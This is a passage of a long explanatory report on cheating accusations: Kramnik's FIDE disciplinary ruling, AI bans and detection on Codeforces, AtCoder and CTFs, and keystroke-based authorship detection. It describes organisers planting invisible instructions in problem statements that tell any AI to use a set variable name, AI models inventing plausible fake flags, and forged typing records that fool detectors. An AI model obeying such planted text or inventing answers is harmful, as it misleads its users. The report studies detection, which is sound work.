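Kramnik told FIDE that he had accused nobody. He described his posts as preliminary findings and requests for an investigation that neither FIDE nor Chess.com had carried out. In his view, publishing accurate statistics was not an accusation, and he was not responsible for how other people interpreted them. He said that he had used "Cheating Tuesdays" only a few times, as a joke about the event, and that clear statistics and several top players supported his doubts about it.

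Kramnik said he had a specific technical question about Naroditsky, who he said had admitted running an engine on a second monitor. He wanted to know how the engine could follow the moves on the main screen in real time. He said Naroditsky had answered with insults, and that Kramnik's own videos were a reply to them. He also said that one post the complaint dated to April 2024 was from April 2025.

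Kramnik also challenged the experts, accusing Regan of bias and calling Smerdon's and Rosenthal's research flawed or fabricated. He said nobody could replicate the commission's report from the data and methods it gave. Regan and Sonas similarly complained that he had not disclosed his data, his methods or his team's qualifications. Kramnik replied that they had ignored his extensive publications. He refused to answer the commission's questions, arguing that it had authority only over alleged cheating in FIDE events.

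### What the panel decided

On 3 July 2026, a three-member panel of FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission upheld eight of the eleven charges, two of them unanimously.

| Charge | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespect for others' dignity | Upheld | 2–1 |
| Harassment and vilification | Upheld | 2–1 |
| Bullying, including online | Upheld | 3–0 |
| Psychological abuse | Upheld | 2–1 |
| Breach of integrity and honesty | Dismissed | 2–1 |
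| Breach of responsibility and accountability | Dismissed | 2–1 |
| False or unjustified accusations | Upheld | 2–1 |
| Failure to act as a role model | Upheld | 3–0 |
| Failure to cooperate with the investigation | Upheld | 2–1 |
| Harm to reputation | Dismissed | 2–1 |
| Reckless or manifestly unfounded cheating accusations | Upheld | 2–1 |

The panel banned Kramnik for two years from FIDE competitions and from working as an arbiter, organiser, coach, trainer or federation representative. It suspended the second year, which he will serve only if he commits another breach within a three-year probation period. He must also do 12 months of unpaid service for the chess community. The panel imposed no fine because it interpreted FIDE's rules as forbidding a ban and a fine for the same breach.

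The ruling concerned how Kramnik had made his allegations. The panel did not decide whether any of the players had cheated, and FIDE said in its announcement that the proceedings were not meant to determine whether his method was scientifically valid. The panel thought the experts could not prove the method unreliable without a full description of it. It added that even a reliable method would not have excused the offences.

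All three panel members agreed on the bullying charge. They cited a pattern of posts that included the phrases "chess mafia", "draw your own conclusions" and "Enjoy". In their view, a reasonable person who saw the first hostile reactions would have stopped or changed approach. Kramnik said he had never intended to bully anyone, but the panel judged intent by how a reasonable person or the target would experience the posts.

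### When a suspicion becomes an accusation

One FIDE rule forbids false or unjustified accusations in general, and another forbids reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating. An accuser doesn't break the second rule merely by being wrong, since a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be mistaken.

The majority, Ali Nihat Yazici and Alan Borda, held that a statement can amount to an accusation without saying outright that a player cheated. Repeatedly naming people beside "suspicious" results and inviting readers to draw conclusions can be enough. The accuser also needs grounds specific to that player, not general worries about online cheating. This requirement makes statistical sense, because the base rate of cheating applies equally to everyone in the event.

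The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, disagreed. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, just as the commission had not treated Carlsen's withdrawal from the Sinquefield Cup as one. He also thought Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion, citing public comments by other leading players, including Fabiano Caruana's statement on Reddit that he did not respect Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating. Caruana's comment may support a suspicion about the event, but it gives little reason to suspect any one of the twelve players on Kramnik's list.

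Arfa had a stronger point about Kramnik's method. The whole panel had said that the experts' evidence was too incomplete to prove the method unreliable, but the majority then cited its "methodological shortcomings" as a reason to convict. The majority didn't need that reason, because if Kramnik had not shown that his method worked, he lacked good grounds for naming people, whether or not anyone else could prove that it failed.

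The panel also overstated its case when it said that nobody responsible for another anti-cheating system uses it to publish data about named individuals. Chess.com did that in its 2022 report on Hans Niemann. Its grounds were different, because it had private records and said it had a confession, but the report exposed Niemann to the same kind of public suspicion.

The Management Board relied mainly on web links to posts as evidence. Because links can break and their contents can change, the panel set aside material that did not meet its standard of reliability. It could still convict Kramnik, partly because he acknowledged much of what he had published.

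### Effects on Navara and Naroditsky

Navara told FIDE that the accusations led to trouble sleeping and concentrating, panic attacks, a 68-point fall in his rating and, in mid-June 2024, acute suicidal thoughts. Kramnik denied accusing him of cheating. He said that Navara had misunderstood one of his posts, and that he had then clarified it in public and in a personal letter. He also said that Navara had publicly blamed FIDE for his distress. Kramnik has sued Navara, Chess.com and the news site Chessdom for defamation in Geneva.

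Naroditsky died in October 2025, aged 29. Three friends told FIDE that the allegations had affected him deeply, and that he had lost weight from stress, worried constantly about his reputation and become preoccupied with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission found that Kramnik's repeated allegations had significantly affected several players, including Naroditsky. It said it mentioned his death only for context and was not implying that the allegations had caused it. Kramnik denied any connection, and said Naroditsky had continued to work and had appeared in good spirits in October.

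The panel found that at least one person had suffered significant distress, including panic attacks and withdrawal from competition. It made no finding about the cause of Naroditsky's death. The majority thought Kramnik's standing as a former world champion had made his statements more credible and more harmful. Naroditsky had made a similar point in an October 2024 interview, saying that Kramnik "has a lot of authority".

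A player wrongly flagged in a private review can lose an account, but after a false public accusation, suspicion can follow the player to every later tournament, and the player has no way to end it. To rebut the accusation against Nakamura, Rosenthal needed the results of nearly 300,000 games, and he still could not prove that Nakamura had never cheated.

### The appeal

Kramnik called the decision an "unlawful verdict", according to World Chess. Алешин (2026) reported in *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ* that he appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations. He appealed both within FIDE and to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026). In September he said he had also sued FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages.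 By 5 December neither appeal body had announced a decision.

### Raising a suspicion in private

The majority said Kramnik should have used FIDE's confidential reporting procedures. In its view, his analysis might have justified a private inquiry, but not public allegations. This advice is practical for an in-person FIDE tournament, because an arbiter can watch the player or order a search, and FIDE can run the full statistical test.

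The panel gave FIDE's Fair Play Commission authority over "all cheating-related matters", but this is less helpful for an event like Titled Tuesday, because Chess.com runs the event and holds the records that might settle a case. The site investigates in private, so someone who reports an opponent may not know whether it ignored the report, cleared the opponent or quietly imposed a penalty.

Kramnik said he had tried to work with FIDE and Chess.com and that both had ignored him. When the panel dismissed the integrity charge, it accepted that he had offered FIDE his detection system and that nothing had come of the offer. Offering a system is different from reporting particular games, but a player who gets no answer to either has a reason to go public.

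A private report is more useful if the player identifies the games, explains the choice and includes the results of the same test for comparable players. Smerdon made that comparison for Nakamura's streaks by checking the top 50, and Kramnik could have done the same before he posted anything. The site could acknowledge the report and confirm when it had reviewed the games, without revealing its methods or findings. An outside reviewer could also check a sample of the reports the site rejected.

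A player who thinks the whole system is failing can make that case without naming suspects. Chess.com estimated the cheating rate in Titled Tuesday from the surplus of unexpectedly good results, and a critic could publish a similar estimate along with the method and data. This would put pressure on the organiser without requiring any individual to prove their innocence.

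## AI bans in programming and security contests

Investigators can test dozens of moves from a chess game, but a programming contest gives them only a few finished programs from each contestant and the submission times.

Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, holds rounds lasting a few hours in which contestants write programs to solve a list of problems, arranged roughly from easy to hard. An online judge checks each submission by running it on tests prepared in advance (Hort and Moonen, 2025, *Codehacks*). Contestants gain or lose rating points after each round, as in chess. The site shows its lowest-rated users' names in grey and calls its highest-rated contestants legendary grandmasters.

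Programming contests suit language models very well because each problem is a self-contained text, the answer is also text, and the judge quickly reports whether the answer works. A cheater may need only one reply per problem, whereas a chess cheater has to consult an engine repeatedly.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 model had a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests, better than 93% of human competitors, according to The Decoder. By February 2026, Google had reported a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, as dhuamanilu (2026) noted on Codeforces. About eight people on the site had a higher rating that spring.

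In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all 12 human finalists in both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). One division has problems with exact answers, and the other, called heuristic, has open-ended problems in which contestants keep improving a score. In the exact division the system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The underlying model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. The finals system also had software that let it spend extra computing time on each problem. But an ordinary contestant could gain a lot from such a model without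 beating the world's best.

### The Codeforces rule

Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, wrote that contestants may use AI for direct translation of a problem, minor code completion and boilerplate such as input and output functions. They may not give a model any part of the problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it why a program failed. The rule covers rated rounds, and people may still use AI for practice. The text was unchanged in April 2026.

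Permitted completion and forbidden code generation can look identical from the outside, so the rule relies on a principle Codeforces already used against copying. If two contestants' programs match, and the matching code was not on the public internet before the round, the site treats the match as evidence of cheating. It does not have to show that a model wrote the code, only that the two programs probably had a common source, which could be a friend, a Telegram group or the same model.

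When a user objected that a model might write a different program for each person, MikeMirzayanov replied that the site also couldn't tell whether someone was working alone or with a large team. "We cannot enforce all the rules strictly," he wrote.

### How software compares programs

Comparing two programs' text directly would miss a copy with renamed variables, so similarity tools strip out such details first. JPlag, one of these tools, converts each program into a string of standard symbols, as *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) explains. The lines "total = total + price" and "s = s + x" would then look the same, because both assign the sum of two variables to a variable. JPlag covers as much of one string as it can with matching pieces of the other and gives a score from 0 to 1.

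Moss, developed at Stanford University, works like fingerprinting. According to *PasteTrace* (2025), it converts short overlapping fragments of each program into numbers and compares a selection of those numbers. Moving a function to another part of the file leaves most of its fragments intact, so Moss still finds the match.

Two people who have never met can submit similar code if they ask the same model. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples of correct solutions to the Codeforces problem "The Great Game". In one pair of programs from the same model, the matching parts made up 78% of one file and 79% of the other. Another pair, chosen for its relatively low similarity score, was still similar in style and structure. Three human solutions had similarity scores of zero when compared with one another.

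These are examples, not a measured rate. Models can also write the same solution in many styles. In the interviews for *FAIR* (2025), contest organisers admitted that detection is never perfect, and participants described people using models to disguise shared code. A match may therefore show that two people used the same model, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that either person worked alone.

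Detectors that try to recognise AI-written code directly would not need a match, but *PasteTrace* calls them unreliable and warns of their high false positive rate.

### Innocent matches

Suppose 10,000 people solve the same problem and the software compares every program with every other. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

If two honest programs have a 1 in 10 million chance of matching, software that compares 50 million pairs should find about five innocent matches and put about ten honest people under suspicion. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of contestants. A user commenting on a proposal by soullless said most rounds have 30,000 contestants. If all of them solved the problem, there would be 450 million pairs and about 45 innocent matches. A round also has several problems, and each one adds more pairs to compare.

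This is the look-elsewhere effect again, which would not arise if staff compared only two programs they already had reason to suspect. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) repeats the advice that it shouldn't matter whether Moss or a person first noticed a match, because the argument for plagiarism "should stand on its own". Having a person examine the code is good advice, but if the argument is that the match is too unlikely to be a coincidence, the number of pairs the software searched does matter.

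The chance of an innocent match also depends heavily on the problem. Suppose writing a program involves a series of independent choices, such as whether to count up or down, and two honest contestants agree on each choice half the time. Each additional choice then halves the chance that they agree on all of them.

| Choices in the program | Chance that two honest programs match | Innocent pairs among 10,000 programs |
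|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 48,823 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.05 million | 48 |
| 24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 3 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 0.05 |

Real programmers agree more often than that because they learn the same conventions. If 80% of people make the usual choice each time, two people will make the same choice 68% of the time. With 30 choices in a program, about 470 pairs would still match without any cheating.

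A short program is weak evidence of cheating by itself. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) notes that on short or simple tasks, Moss can report high similarity across many submissions even when nobody colluded. The Codeforces exception for code that was already public protects contestants who copied the same textbook algorithm, but not two who had the same idea during the round.

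If 40 long programs all match one another, they probably have a common source, because five chance pairs among 10,000 people will almost never have a member in common. On a short problem, programs may match just because there is one obvious way to write the solution. A shared bug or a shared line that does nothing is better evidence than a shared solution, because nobody needed to write it to solve the problem.

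### Removing people by hand

Codeforces staff also look for contestants who do far better than their rating suggests. This check caused trouble at Global Round 29 in September 2025. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, said that the 4,500-point problem G, on number theory, got more correct solutions than the 3,000-point problem F.

In the thread *UPD. The rating finally roll back. Cheers*, one of the organisers said they had tried the problems on several AI tools beforehand but had no access to the €200-a-month version of ChatGPT, which could solve problem G. Staff removed suspected cheats during and after the round, then revised the ratings. The organiser thanked the staff but said that doing everything manually "does not seem sustainable".

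One user complained that staff seemed to have removed all the correct solutions from low-rated participants. Um_nik, who had not taken part in the removals, said that staff had used some "very questionable" methods and that there might have been several false positives.

A rating measures a mixture of skills, but a problem may need only one of them. A 13-year-old wrote in the thread that they had worked out the mathematics of problem G on paper in about 30 minutes but lacked the experience to program it. If they had been slightly better at programming, they would have looked very much like a cheat.

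The number of people removed gives a rough idea of how much cheating staff find. After the clean-up of the Goodbye 2025 round, ink65536 moved up from 3,141st place to 3,017th, so staff had removed 124, or about 4%, of the people ranked higher. ink65536 took this as the share who had used AI, but it may also include people who copied from each other or were removed by mistake, and it leaves out everyone staff missed.

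### A disputed ban

In March 2026 Codeforces disabled the account of AhmetKaan, a mentor in the Turkish programming olympiad community who had been on the site for more than seven years. His friends appealed, and on 11 March staff explained their decision in *Why we won't revoke AhmetKaan ban*. Staff member Vladosiya acknowledged that there could be no absolute proof, because Codeforces has no access to private conversations with AI tools and the submissions are its only reliable data.

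Vladosiya wrote that AhmetKaan had solved problem E2 in four and a half minutes, a speed that only a few legendary grandmasters had approached. According to AhmetKaan's side, as given in *Addressing the AI Allegations Against AhmetKaan* (erkam, 2026), he had found solutions to E2 and its easier version, E1, before he began writing either. He submitted E1 at 19:31, returned to problem D, made a failed submission on it at 19:42, and submitted E2 at 19:47.

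The four and a half minutes therefore seem to be the time between two submissions. He could have spent at most that long typing after the failed attempt, but he may have been thinking about E2 for much longer. Codeforces had no record of when he began to write the program.

Staff also found strange changes between AhmetKaan's attempts at problem D. He had renamed two variables from m1 and m2 to min1 and min2, a constant kept appearing and disappearing, and the spacing changed inconsistently. Vladosiya thought nobody in a hurry would do this. erkam replied that AhmetKaan had been switching between two editors and two versions of the program, and had twice submitted the test version by mistake. erkam also argued that a model would have formatted the code more consistently. The messy formatting helps decide the matter only if it is much more common in AI-written code than in human-written code,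 or the reverse, and nobody had measured that.

A third reason was that he had done unusually well in three rounds in a row. erkam said he had reached a similar level before, but never three times in a row. If an honest contestant has a 5% chance of doing that well in any one round, the chance of doing so in three particular rounds is 1 in 8,000, so about four of 30,000 honest contestants would do it by luck alone. The chance is higher for a contestant who is improving.

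Vladosiya also cited second accounts and earlier cases of shared code. After a user pointed out that one cited pair of submissions was in the wrong order, Vladosiya replaced the pair. Past violations may justify a ban on their own, but they don't show that a model wrote these programs.

The appeal did little to answer the technical evidence. carcinisation, who started it, had asked friends to vouch for AhmetKaan and later regretted not checking all the submissions first. One friend who did check them could confirm parts of the defence but found other parts hard to explain, and concluded that it was better for the account to stay disabled. There was probably stronger evidence for the ban than a single odd submission, but the published evidence isn't enough to estimate the chance that the ban was a mistake.

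### Hidden instructions

Contest organisers can get much stronger evidence by planting instructions that lead an AI to write something an honest contestant would not. *The most annoying user of Codeforces in Tajikistan* (d1nOzavr1k, 2026) reports that recent problem statements contained invisible text telling any AI to give its variables a particular name, such as "variable12531", and that staff then blocked every user whose code contained that name.

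Two honest programmers might both call a variable "total", but neither would come up with "variable12531", so the method avoids innocent matches however many people enter. The main risk is that a permitted AI translation could reveal the hidden instruction to an honest contestant, who might take it for part of the problem. The method also catches only people who submit a model's answer without reading it carefully.

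### Proposals from contestants

A record of how the code developed could have settled some of the questions about E2. In early 2026 soullless proposed that contestants run Xeppelin, an open-source program that logs changes to the files they are working on but doesn't record the screen, keyboard or network. Contestants would submit the log with their solutions after the round.

soullless expected copied solutions to show a long idle period, one large change to the file, almost no edits and then an accepted submission. The log would be a reason to look more closely, not proof. Contestants who submitted one would get a "verified" label next to their result, and everyone else would keep their rating but without the label.

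Other users pointed out that Xeppelin was designed for teams to study their own practice contests and requires a particular way of working. An honest contestant may paste in a prepared template, and some editors rewrite the whole file on every save. A log made on a contestant's own computer is also only as trustworthy as the contestant. The proposal would not catch people who get the idea from a model and write the program themselves, and soullless agreed that this problem had no solution.

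vn4k (2026), in *Enough Is Enough*, proposed an automatic system instead. It would combine a classifier of AI-written code with solving times and give every contestant a score on every problem, from −1 for certainly honest to 1 for certainly cheating. By vn4k's own account, the classifier detects only obvious cases, partly because its AI-written training examples were too easy. vn4k asked users for more labelled code from cheats. Those labels would presumably come from people whom staff had already caught, so they too would be skewed towards obvious cheating.

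GUM suggested that highly rated volunteers judge suspicious contestants from anonymised data. They would compare each contestant's performance with their earlier contests and then vote. This would keep friends from influencing the decision by vouching for a contestant, as they tried to do for AhmetKaan, but it would not give the judges a better way to tell a sudden improvement from cheating.

### Accepting some cheating

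Um_nik argues that nobody can completely prevent cheating in online contests and that honest contestants will have to adapt. Codeforces has no rule that problems must be too hard for AI, and Um_nik doubts that it will ever adopt one.

Um_nik considered the worst effect of the cheating at Global Round 29 to be that it misled honest participants. They saw how many people had solved problem G, assumed it was easy, and skipped E or F to attempt it. Organisers could prevent this without deciding who cheated by hiding the standings and the number of solutions during a round. But that would not restore the rating points people lose to cheaters. Several users in the round's thread said that Codeforces ratings can help students in India get job interviews, so those points may matter outside the site.

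A comment under Um_nik's post explains why programming contests can't simply copy the methods used in chess. Suppose a contestant has an even chance of solving the hardest problem within their reach, and gets help with that one problem in every round. An honest contestant with the same odds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving ten in a row, so about 29 of 30,000 honest contestants would have the same record. Ten rounds provide only ten such results, far fewer than the moves in a single chess game.

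In November 2024, AtCoder, the Japanese site that holds the World Tour Finals, tightened its restrictions on AI in most of its beginner and regular contests but exempted its hardest series, the Grand Contest. It planned to use only problems that AI could not solve in that series, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024). AtCoder had also exempted the upper division of the regular contest, but ended that exemption when models began solving many of the easier problems, according to its *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*. In October 2025, it extended the ban to the Grand Contest.

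### AtCoder's changing rules

AtCoder's October 2025 rules also banned AI code completion, which Codeforces allows. AtCoder said in *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) that it had found it hard to decide how much completion was acceptable, and that completion tools could offer sophisticated suggestions the contestant hadn't asked for. Contestants may still use a chatbot for translation, but they must use AtCoder's exact wording for the request (AtCoder, 2025). AtCoder warned that it might block groups of users or take legal action if many people clearly broke the rules.

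AtCoder's heuristic contests stayed more open to AI for longer. Contestants could ask a model for ideas and code, but could not have it improve a solution automatically through repeated runs. By July 2026 that distinction had become unworkable because some chatbots would test and improve their own code in response to an ordinary request, as AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains. A contestant could therefore break the rule without meaning to.

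AtCoder banned most AI use in its short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons. Models had become so capable that results no longer depended enough on the contestants' own thinking, and people who could pay for better models had an advantage. Sakana AI's agent had already beaten 804 people in a four-hour contest of this kind.

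AtCoder's new rules for heuristic contests allow specific code-completion features from GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains, because heuristic solutions need much more code. AtCoder bans the same features in its other contests because a comment in the code can act as a prompt. It expects completion to have a limited effect in heuristic contests because the tools spend little time on a problem before responding. That reasoning will hold only while fast models remain much weaker than slow ones.

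The site does not want to tighten its rules every time models improve. For its long heuristic contests, it plans separate divisions for people working without AI and people working with it. It may later give each contestant a fixed allowance on an official model and ban all other models. Separate divisions would let people who like working with AI do so openly, but the site would still have to detect cheating in the human-only division.

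### Trust and enforcement in security contests

People now make the same arguments about capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which teams solve computer-security puzzles. Each solution reveals hidden text, called a flag, which the team submits for points.

LakeCTF, held by the Swiss university EPFL, bans all language models and other generative AI, including code completion, but allows machine translation. Its organisers rejected a partial ban because they wanted a rule that everyone would understand, and because free models might soon be good enough to solve the puzzles. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says that the organisers will not enforce the ban. They rely on trust, as they do to stop teams from sharing flags or getting outside help. Without enforcement, honest teams cannot know how many of the teams ranked above them followed the rule.

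RITSEC, the student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried strict enforcement at its 2026 contest. Teams could ask a model general questions, such as how a type of attack works, but could not give it the puzzle files. They also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so no team could explain a burst of solutions by claiming to have saved them up.

The lead puzzle-writer designed several puzzles to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a model almost no time. Many teams solved them within ten minutes. The organisers disqualified no team for speed alone, but they asked many suspicious teams how they had solved the puzzles. Teams that had done the work themselves were usually happy to explain it, often with opinions about the puzzle. Most of the others sent polished documents that read like a model's output.

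The organisers disqualified teams whose explanations were blatantly AI-written. This risks punishing teams that solved a puzzle honestly and then used a model to write up the solution in English. A short conversation about the puzzle would better test whether the team understood it.

Most disqualifications came from made-up flags. A model that can't solve a puzzle sometimes invents a plausible flag, and a team that trusts the model will submit it. In these cases, the organisers disqualified teams first and questioned them only if they appealed. People can guess flags too, so a made-up flag is weaker evidence than a planted variable name, but the organisers thought flags invented by models were very easy to recognise.

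In all, RITSEC disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams, or about 13%. The true share of cheats was probably higher, because the organisers had time to check only the top of the scoreboard. RITSEC disqualified 28 of the 36 teams from the world's top 50 that took part. The organiser believed that staff at two AI companies, Anthropic and Z.ai, were running two of the disqualified teams. Someone at Anthropic responded to the complaint by saying the company was adding safeguards to prevent this.

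About 20 teams appealed, and the organisers reinstated one. At least one in roughly a hundred disqualifications was therefore wrong, and the true rate may be higher because most teams never appealed. The organisers also learned from the appeals that some teams had been disqualified because a few members used AI and lied to their teammates about it. RITSEC was right that those teams had broken the rules, but disqualifying them also penalised members who had followed the rules.

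## Typing, pasting and editing records as evidence

When Codeforces banned AhmetKaan, it knew that he had submitted two programs four and a half minutes apart, but not when he had started writing the second one. Universities can often find out more. If students work in software that saves each version or keystroke, an investigator can examine how they produced the work as well as the result.

A good model's finished work can look just like a good student's, but composing a text is a different process from copying one. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) explains that someone composing has to think of ideas, put them into words, type them and evaluate the result, whereas someone copying mostly just types. *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024) found more pauses before words and sentences in authentic essays than in copied ones. Writers who are composing also delete, reword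 and go back. Copied text tends to arrive in a block if pasted, or at an even pace if retyped.

### Argus at Purdue University

In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks for such blocks, among other things, in a large C programming course at Purdue University. Students complete 13 assignments on a university server. The server saves a copy of their program each time they test it, and the course tells them about this.

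Argus adds up several weighted indicators to give each student a score. Some concern style, such as C features that the course doesn't teach and the assignment doesn't need, like inline functions, which professional programmers use to make code run faster. Argus also counts comments that name a language model, since students sometimes paste more than they meant to. The team set the weights by giving old assignments to current language models and noting which features kept appearing.

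Argus takes its behavioural indicators from the saved copies. It compares the time between the first copy and the final submission with the length of the assignment. It also checks for bursts of at least 30 new lines added at a rate of 15 or more a minute. A line every four seconds is very fast for a student who is working out the program while typing.

Argus gives less weight to features that are common in the class, so an assignment that calls for an unusual feature doesn't put everyone under suspicion. The weight is inversely proportional to the share of students who use the feature, so one that 40% use counts an eighth as much as one that 5% use. Argus therefore also becomes less sensitive to a model's habits as more students use the model.

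### Old homework as a check

Nobody knows exactly which students used a model, but Purdue has homework from before capable models were widely available. The team ran Argus on 42,695 submissions from six spring semesters with the same instructor and similar assignments. The table also shows the correlation between students' Argus scores and their supervised exam results. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that students with higher Argus scores tended to do worse on the exams.

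| Spring semester | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

The low averages in 2020 and 2022 are good evidence that students' ordinary habits rarely produce high scores, but they are weaker evidence about any individual student. The highest scores in earlier semesters were 40 to 45, more than three times the 2026 average. If any of those scores came from 2020 or 2022, something other than AI use almost certainly produced them.

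A high score leads to a staff review before any accusation. In spring 2026, three members of staff reviewed the 300 students with the highest scores, plus anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. They judged each student separately and then agreed on a verdict, giving students the benefit of the doubt. The median review took about a minute and a half. They flagged 267 (45.7%) of the 584 students who had completed the first midterm exam.

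Staff did not review homework from the earlier semesters in this way, so that homework can be used to test the score but not the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers could have measured their own false positive rate by reviewing 2022 homework mixed in with the rest, without knowing which was which.

Staff found too little evidence against four of the 150 highest scorers. Some of those students had pasted text from the assignment instructions, and others used features the course hadn't taught so consistently that they had probably programmed before. If staff flagged the other 146, about 120 of the flagged students ranked below the top 150, where the evidence was presumably weaker.

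Staff also ran the similarity tool Moss, which found only two or three suspicious cases per assignment, far fewer than in previous years. The drop may be because students who might once have copied from a classmate now ask an AI model instead.

### What the exam results add

Students take the course's exams in person, on paper and without help. In 2026 the flagged students averaged 61.9% across three exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, those with five averaged 59.0%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

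These results support the flags for the group as a whole because they are evidence against the most obvious innocent explanation, that most of the flagged students were simply experienced programmers. Experienced programmers write quickly and use features the course hasn't taught, but they should also have done better than their classmates in the exams, not worse. In 2020, students with higher Argus scores did do slightly better.

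Racovan and colleagues suggest that students who rely on models learn less. Struggling students may also be more likely to use a model in the first place. The difference matters for teaching, but under either explanation the flagged students would be those who used AI.

However, the gap could exist even if many of the flagged students were falsely accused. If a fifth of them, about 53 people, were honest and averaged 73.5% like the unflagged students, the rest would need to average 59.0% for the whole flagged group to average 61.9%.

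An exam mark is also weak evidence about one student, because many honest students do badly in exams. If marks in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 18 points, a mark of 61.9% is only about 1.2 times as common among flagged students as among the others.

### Telling composing from retyping

Saved copies can show a large paste but little about how someone typed. Keystroke researchers usually disable pasting and try to tell from timing alone whether a person is composing or copying. In 2024, *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* reported 99% accuracy at distinguishing authentic essays from retyped ones. Two studies in 2025 used harder tests, including some with paraphrased AI answers.

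For *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025), Roh, Kumar and Ngo had 69 Korean university students answer questions unaided, paraphrase ChatGPT's answers, and retype its answers word for word. They tested each detector only on students whose data had not been used to train it. The best detector used how long each key was held down and the time between keystrokes. It correctly identified all of the retyped work, 83% of the paraphrased work and 95% of the unaided work.

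The 95% figure means the detector wrongly classed about one honest student in 20 as having copied or paraphrased. If a course used it on 13 assignments and its errors were independent, an honest student would have a 47% chance of at least one false flag. More likely, the errors would recur for the same few students, such as those with unusual typing habits, and their repeated false flags would look like strong evidence of cheating.

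Detectors also learned typing patterns that depended on the task. When Roh and colleagues trained the timing detectors on easier questions and tested them on harder ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below 72%. Detectors that used pauses, deletions and bursts of writing stayed more accurate, at 81% to 87%.

Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, combined four typing datasets. In two, 34 students retyped ChatGPT's answers and 90 paraphrased a model's answers. The other two, with 196 and 157 people, involved no AI; participants retyped either a speech or their own earlier writing. The table gives results for LightGBM, one of the paper's detection methods.

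| Test | Honest work flagged | Copied or assisted work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New people from the same four collections | 2.3% | 96.6% |
| New topic (gun control) | 15.4% | 78.0% |
| Paraphrased AI answers, after training on similar ones | 26.3% | 84.1% |
| AI-assisted students, after training only on the collections without AI | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| People retyping a speech, after training on the other collections | 35.5% | 87.6% |

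The method worked well on new people when everything else resembled its training data. But when it was trained on people retyping ordinary text, it missed about 95% of the AI-assisted work.

In a group of 1,000 students, 100 of whom copy, a detector with the error rates in the first row would flag 97 copiers and 21 honest students. With the error rates in the second row, it would flag 78 copiers and 139 honest students, so most of the flagged students would be honest. Even the better results may somewhat overstate accuracy, because the students in the AI experiments always worked unaided first, and practice or boredom could account for some of the difference in their typing.

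Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, tested 4,971 writers. The method relies partly on the idea that people slow down at harder content when composing but hardly do when copying. It had an AUC of 0.83 on writers left out of training. If the scores of honest writers and copiers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest writers would catch only about 16% of copiers.

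Supervisors can still use a weak test to decide whom to watch. The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, uses keystroke and mouse data to alert its human proctors to possible copying, according to *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025). Rajesh Kumar of Bucknell University, who co-wrote both of the 2025 studies, does not think typing patterns alone should decide misconduct cases. In *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty* (Ferlazzo, 2026), he says researchers still need to test the method outside controlled experiments.

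### Forged typing records

These results also depend on the typing record being genuine. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026), Condrey showed that people can forge timing evidence. Each of the five detectors he tested accepted nearly all of the forged records. He also argued that even a genuine record can confirm only that a person typed the text, not that they composed it.

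Both of the 2025 studies tested keystroke systems on people retyping a model's text, which Condrey wrote had not been done. Their results suggest that timing carries some information about copying, though often too little to support an accusation. The argument about genuine records therefore goes too far if it means that timing carries no such information. Condrey had trained his detectors to distinguish people from automated input, so their training gave them no basis for rejecting a person who was copying.

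Forgery is a more serious problem. With the simple timing measure Condrey examined, a threshold strict enough to reject the majority of the most realistic forgeries would also reject more than 16% of honest typists. Mehta and colleagues found that two of their three detectors accepted forged records as genuine more than 90% of the time. After they trained those two on similar forgeries, both caught every forged record, but they might still miss forgeries made in another way.

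### Copying and pasting in online surveys

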